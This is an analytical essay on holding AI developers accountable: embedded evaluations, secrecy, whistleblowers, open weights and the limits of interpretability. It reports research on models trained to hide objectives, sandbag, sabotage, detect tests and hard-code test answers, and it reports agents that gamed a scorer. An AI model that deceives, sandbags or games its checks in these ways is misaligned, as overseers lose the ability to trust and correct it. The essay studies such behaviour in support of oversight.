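OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four assessors. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for results). Transluce, a nonprofit lab, will review OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire, which studies the insides of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults, so its role is closer to contract work than to an audit.

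The access has tight limits. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher who says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that nobody can see the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes METR's assignment as less expansive than METR had proposed. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

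Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but thinks it doesn't meet Altman's commitment, which seems right. He quotes an unusual term in Apollo's agreement, under which Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. This is much better than silence, but readers still wouldn't know what the employee had said.

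Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies ignore the findings. Australian officials similarly ignored the early legal advice on Robodebt.

### Security, misuse and competition

Developers give three main reasons for secrecy. One is security, which is a very good reason to protect a closed model's weights, because anyone who copies the file has the whole model and can train away its safeguards. Security can also justify hiding how a monitoring system works, because models can game a published test much as people might game a published formula. The Hugging Face agents, for example, had read the ExploitGym paper and used it to guess how the scorer would judge them. But security doesn't justify hiding how many incidents there were or when they happened.

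The danger of misuse is a good reason to withhold working attack methods and some results of tests involving biological weapons. A company can usually leave out those details and still report what went wrong. This reason is also weaker once someone has fixed the security flaw an AI agent exploited.

Competition is the hardest reason to assess. AI companies have rivals, unlike Idaho's Medicaid programme. Anthropic also defends its secrecy on safety grounds. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that revealing what drives the speedup risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

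This could be true, but it is also convenient for a company preparing to sell shares. A source told Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that the evidence that would help a rival is often the same evidence that shows how dangerous a model is. In Anthropic's favour, METR could publish awkward conclusions, including that the company had sped up while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. However, Reuters reports that in early October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic says this does not describe all its discussions. It says evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, while it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones.

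All three reasons are much weaker as arguments against showing the evidence in confidence to someone the company can't dismiss. A voluntary evaluator depends on being invited back. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their awareness of this affected some judgement calls in editing their report, although they stand by its conclusions. A regulator with the power to demand documents wouldn't have that problem, but it would need staff who could understand them.

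### Whistleblowers

Employees can disclose what a company keeps secret without an invitation or a court order. The law professor Sonia Katyal argues in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that protecting whistleblowers could counterbalance trade secrecy where governments are reluctant to regulate. One of her examples is Christopher Wylie, who risked being sued for breaking his non-disclosure agreements when he revealed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook profiles.

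Neither US trade-secret law nor California's SB 53 clearly protects people who contact embedded evaluators such as METR or Apollo. Trade-secret law shields people who report a suspected crime in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. SB 53 protects safety staff who warn the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a catastrophic risk.

OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that is true, evaluators who depend on employees to tell them what they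 are missing will learn less.

### Do open weights help?

Some developers publish their models' weights. Researchers can then repeat experiments without permission, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's model, and study the model's internal calculations. Publishing the weights ends the secrecy around them but doesn't make them any easier to read.

Releasing a model's weights often leaves other secrets in place. Among open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points in the 2025 index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, well below the average for all companies. Someone with the weights of a DeepSeek model can run it, but can't work out from them what data it was trained on or which tests it failed. EU law partly addresses this by applying its documentation duties to the most powerful models even when they have an open licence.

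Open weights can make incidents harder to see. A company that runs its own model has logs of what the model did, and a court or regulator can demand them. When thousands of people run copies on their own machines, there is no central log, and the developer can't switch the copies off. Researchers anywhere could have tried to reproduce the attack if they had the weights of the Hugging Face agents, but they would still have needed OpenAI's transcripts to find out what happened in July.

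## Does the record count against interpretability as a safety remedy?

Someone who downloads an open model gets billions of numbers with no explanation of what they do. Interpretability researchers try to provide one. If they succeed, their work will remedy technical inscrutability, much as disclosure remedies secrecy. But agencies kept faulty benefit systems running for years even though experts could read the rules, so it's unclear how much a readable model would help.

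The best-known case for interpretability research is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argues that developers choose the conditions for training a model but not the mechanisms that result, so nobody can rule out that it has learned to deceive people or seek power. He compares asking the model to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. He adds that the same ignorance makes the danger hard to prove, so people who find the theoretical arguments weak have little reason to change their minds.

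Amodei wants something like an MRI scan for AI. A developer would scan a model for a tendency to lie or for weak safeguards, retrain it, and scan it again. He said he would bet on this becoming reliable within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He worried that very powerful AI might arrive first.

### What the methods do

As a neural network processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely stands for a single concept, because the network represents more concepts than a layer has numbers. Researchers can train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a much longer list in which only a few entries are nonzero at a time. Many of these entries, called features, match something a person can name, such as hedging. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million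 features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts, which would mean researchers had found about 3% at most.

Researchers also trace how features affect one another. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to activate Austin. This is the closest anyone has come to tracing a case through a neural network, because the steps have names, as in the French tax program. When Amodei wrote his essay, researchers had found only a few of these chains, all by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

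A probe is much simpler. Researchers collect activations from, say, honest and deceptive answers and fit a formula that tells the two apart, much as Caf's statisticians fitted one to benefit files. Steering means adding a pattern to the activations to see how the model's behaviour changes.

Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that probes are a "really boring technique" that works. In a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said his team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now prefers narrower work it can test on existing ones. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet's ability to detect when it is being tested, where simple steering outperformed more complicated methods.

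### Looking for a goal that someone has hidden

In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). They then asked four teams, with different access to the model, to find out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective, and Amodei says some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools.

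The experiment is good evidence that auditors can find a concealed objective, but weak evidence about what they need to do so. The teams differed in their access, methods and members, and four results are too few to separate the effects of these differences. The same people also can't repeat the experiment once they know the answer.

Anthropic therefore had AI agents play the same game. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that a single agent won 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a way to search the model's training data were key to winning. Searching training data requires no understanding of the network, and a company could already let an outside auditor do it, so part of the apparent scientific success came from access. The interpretability tools depended on access as well, because nobody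 can read a model's activations without its weights or its owner's help. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agents, so the scores may somewhat overstate their ability.

Sheshadri and colleagues offer a better comparison of tools. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent chatted with each model, usually with one extra tool to help, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

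With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% without looking inside the model. It had another model write many varied openings, which the investigated model continued as plain text. Tools that used activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models trained harder not to confess. Steering models towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have.

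This is a poor result for interpretability, but it doesn't justify limiting outsiders to a public chat window. Users normally can't remove the chat format there, so even the best tool in the study requires a developer's cooperation or open weights.

The agents also failed to follow up on good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the tests' expected answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable model might have pursued this evidence.

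The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder game, in which some models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that the investigators could look inside the models but classified only one of five correctly. When they could also retrain the models, they got two right. Probes did better than questioning the models but raised false alarms.

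Anthropic had more success with an easier task. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a person working with an auditing agent identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it, and didn't flag two harmless ones. The task was easier because Anthropic hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. On this evidence, the company's goal for 2027 still looks far off.

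### The sceptic's argument

Suppose, though, that the research succeeds. A sceptic could still use the government cases to argue that it won't make much difference:

1. Experts could read the rules of the systems that did harm.
2. The harm went on for years anyway.
3. The delay arose because critics lacked access to the rules or the authority to stop them.
4. Making AI models readable therefore won't, by itself, get them corrected.

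Experts could mostly read the rules, but reading them didn't always reveal the fault. Idaho's formula didn't show that the state had fitted it to a fifth of its records. Some of Horizon's bugs puzzled Fujitsu's own support staff for years. The sceptic can concede both cases and still cite Robodebt, where the fault was a single division in the calculation.

The harm did last for years in the best-known cases, but those are the cases that became scandals, so they can't show that readability makes no difference. The sceptic, however, only has to argue that readability isn't enough.

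The explanation of the delay is less certain. The plaintiffs in Idaho spent four years proving that a formula they already had was unreliable, and much of that time went into understanding it. The sceptic can fairly reply that they were short of data, money and statisticians and didn't need a new science. In Robodebt even those weren't lacking, because government lawyers had identified the problem before the scheme began.

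The record supports the conclusion that interpretability by itself is not an adequate safety remedy. Few advocates would disagree, and Amodei also wants laws that make companies disclose their safety practices. Interpretability may still be a good investment, because its value depends on what else is missing. In a hypothetical case, a fault gets corrected only if someone finds it and someone with authority then acts.

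| | Chance of finding the fault | Chance that someone acts | Chance of correction | If every fault were found | If every finding led to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit formula, after disclosure | 90% | 30% | 27% | 30% | 90% |
| Frontier model | 20% | 30% | 6% | 30% | 20% |

Better reading hardly helps correct the benefit formula, since experts already find most of its faults, but it makes correcting the frontier model five times as likely. Nobody knows the true figures, although 20% is close to the 22% average success rate that Sheshadri and colleagues found for their hardest models. The government record covers systems like the benefit formula, so it provides little evidence about the value of reading a frontier model.

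The two chances probably aren't independent, however. Australian officials ignored a fault that anyone could check with a calculator, and a company could more easily dismiss an odd pattern in a model's activations. In the comments on Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a researcher who works on controlling untrustworthy AI doubted that such evidence would convince others that a model is deceptive. Another commenter replied that it would be suspicious if a model reasoned about bioengineering while writing a cake recipe. That would justify further tests, but a company with a product to sell would ask for stronger evidence.

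### Where frontier models differ from benefit formulas

An expert could have read the Arkansas formula at any time, as Brant Fries did in court. A lawyer who obtained a frontier model's weights would find no expert who could explain them in the same way. The sceptic's best examples therefore all come from systems that experts already knew how to read.

Benefit errors also had victims who complained. A model with a hidden aim might do excellent work until it had a good opportunity to act, and until then nobody would have reason to complain. Since a model may also behave better when it recognises a test, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) recommends fitting probes to its activations to find out whether it can tell a test from real use, something complaints could never reveal.

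Some dangerous faults do leave evidence, though. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left notes that investigators could read, so interpretability will matter more if models' written reasoning becomes harder to monitor.

AI companies may also have different motives from governments. The Australian government stood to lose money if it admitted that Robodebt was unlawful. An AI company has commercial reasons to find out whether its model cheats or sabotages code, since customers will notice eventually. Amodei also expects interpretability to give Anthropic an advantage in industries that have to explain their decisions. But a company that wants to know about a fault may not want anyone else to know, and it will be less keen to look for faults if finding them would delay a profitable release.

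Repair also differs, in a way that is less favourable to interpretability. A programmer could fix how Arkansas's algorithm handled cerebral palsy by changing some code, but locating a fault in a neural network doesn't necessarily reveal how to remove it. Developers can also sometimes remove a fault without locating it. Taylor and colleagues found that a little retraining restored the full abilities of underperforming models, although the investigators couldn't reliably tell which models were underperforming.

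### A secret rule and a public network

Suppose two towns offer the heating grant that Anna applied for. Northtown uses a one-page rule that it keeps secret. Southtown uses a neural network that nobody can read, but the town has published the weights so that anyone can run it. The table shows when people outside each town's government could find four faults.

| Fault | Northtown's secret rule | Southtown's public network |
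|---|---|---|
| The office recorded Anna's income wrongly | If her letter states the figure used | If her letter states the figure used, and she can also check whether it changed the result |
| The system counts everyone's back payments as income | If enough claimants compare their letters | After a few dozen pairs of trial runs |
| The system marks people down for being over 65 | If they get data on past decisions | After changing the ages in a large set of files |
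| The system refuses anyone with one very rare combination of facts | Almost never, until someone opens the safe | Possibly never |

Outsiders do better in Southtown on everything except the rare combination because, although they can't read its system, they can run it as often as they like, as journalists did with Rotterdam's welfare model. A leak or a court order would be enough to open Northtown's safe, which would change this immediately.

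The rare combination is much harder to find by trial and error. The first person to read the page in Northtown would see it, but if it occurs in one file in a million, someone who runs 10,000 random files has about a 1% chance of hitting it. A 95% chance takes about 3 million runs, and even then another combination could remain unfound.

A hidden aim in a frontier model is more like the rare-combination fault than the others, because the model might act on it only when it has good evidence that nobody is testing it, and testers can't easily fake that evidence. The case for interpretability is therefore strongest for faults that are rare or concealed, while disclosure and ordinary testing can deal with most others. Unfortunately, current interpretability tools work worst on the models that are best at concealment. Most frontier models are also both locked away, like the system in Northtown's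 safe, and hard to interpret, like Southtown's network, so outsiders can neither read them nor run them freely.

### Do people need to see inside at all?

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, doubts that the science will get as far as the sceptic's argument assumes. The tools for reading a model's internal processes make errors, and it is very hard to prove that something is absent, so a researcher who finds no mechanism for deception may have missed it. Nanda used to think interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive model can produce whatever answers people want to hear, but its internal processes should be harder to fake. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, summarised him as thinking that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

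Nanda doesn't expect tests of behaviour to be highly reliable either, at least against AI far more intelligent than people. He wants to combine several imperfect checks, and values interpretability partly because its mistakes should differ from those of other methods. If two checks each miss 30% of bad models and their mistakes are unrelated, 9% of bad models get past both, but if they miss the same models, the second check adds nothing. This seems the most sensible argument for interpretability research, because it doesn't depend on anyone ever reading a whole model.

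In *Against Interpretability* (2019), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that the concept of interpretability is unclear and that people mostly want it as a means to other ends, such as detecting discrimination or justifying a decision. They can often pursue those ends directly. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* makes a similar argument about AI safety, claiming that whatever people hope to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it.

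The government cases mostly support Krishnan. Journalists found bias in Sweden's model, for example, without seeing the model itself. *AuditBench* also gives her some support, since clever prompting beat the internal tools at finding behaviours that models didn't disclose when asked. But every one of those behaviours already showed up in the models' answers, which is how Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that the training had worked. Their benchmark can't test how to deal with an aim that hasn't yet affected a model's output. Krishnan's argument is weakest there, because nobody can tackle such an aim directly.

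Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, denies that any system is wholly inscrutable. He argues that somebody chose each system for a purpose and had reasons to think it was good enough, and that other people can examine those reasons and measure the results. He thinks opacity comes from the relative power of the people who control a system and the people it affects. In his view, calling a system inscrutable excuses its controllers too easily, and using one without adequate checks is malpractice. He also points out that authorities sometimes have all the data they need and don't act on it.

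This describes COMPAS, the French risk scores and Robodebt very well, but it fits frontier AI less well. A model that people use for everything from tax advice to hacking tests has no single purpose to measure it against, and if it can detect that it is being tested, the measurements may be misleading. Kroll's standard is still useful because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. A company that can't show its model is safe enough for a particular use shouldn't put it to that use, whether or not anyone can ever read the model.

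### From a finding to a correction

Someone would be more likely to act on a problem that researchers find inside a model if the law provided a right to inspect, a duty to respond, and a power to halt use.

The right to inspect should belong to someone the company can't dismiss. It should cover the training data, versions of the model without the chat format, and the activations, since auditors have found each useful. A law can require a company to give inspectors this access without specifying which tools they use. Amodei argued in 2025 that it was too early for the law to require scans of models, because nobody could say what such a law should ask for, and that is still a reasonable objection to prescribing a method.

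Australian officials filed away a law firm's draft advice that Robodebt was unlawful. A duty to respond would stop a company from doing the same with inspectors' findings. The company might have 30 days either to fix the problem or to publish evidence that the inspectors were wrong. The inspectors would have to present their finding in a form others could check, ideally by showing how what they found affects the model's behaviour.

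The power to halt use is the most important of the three, but false alarms make it the hardest to design. Suppose one model in 100 has a dangerous hidden aim, and a scan catches 90% of those models but wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. Among 1,000 models, it would flag 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Only 9 of the 108 flagged models, or about 8%, would be dangerous. The investigators in Taylor and colleagues' game had this problem on a small scale when they flagged all three harmless models in the first round.

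A regulator that halted every flagged model would mostly stop harmless ones and soon lose support. It would do better to treat a flag as grounds for more tests and for immediate limits on the riskiest uses, such as letting the model work unsupervised on the company's own systems. If the company couldn't explain the flag by a set deadline, the regulator could halt all use.

Halting a system can hurt people who depend on it, as it did in Arkansas. Regulators will hesitate to switch off a model that hospitals or benefits offices use every day. Developers could make that decision easier by keeping an older, better-tested model ready to take over.
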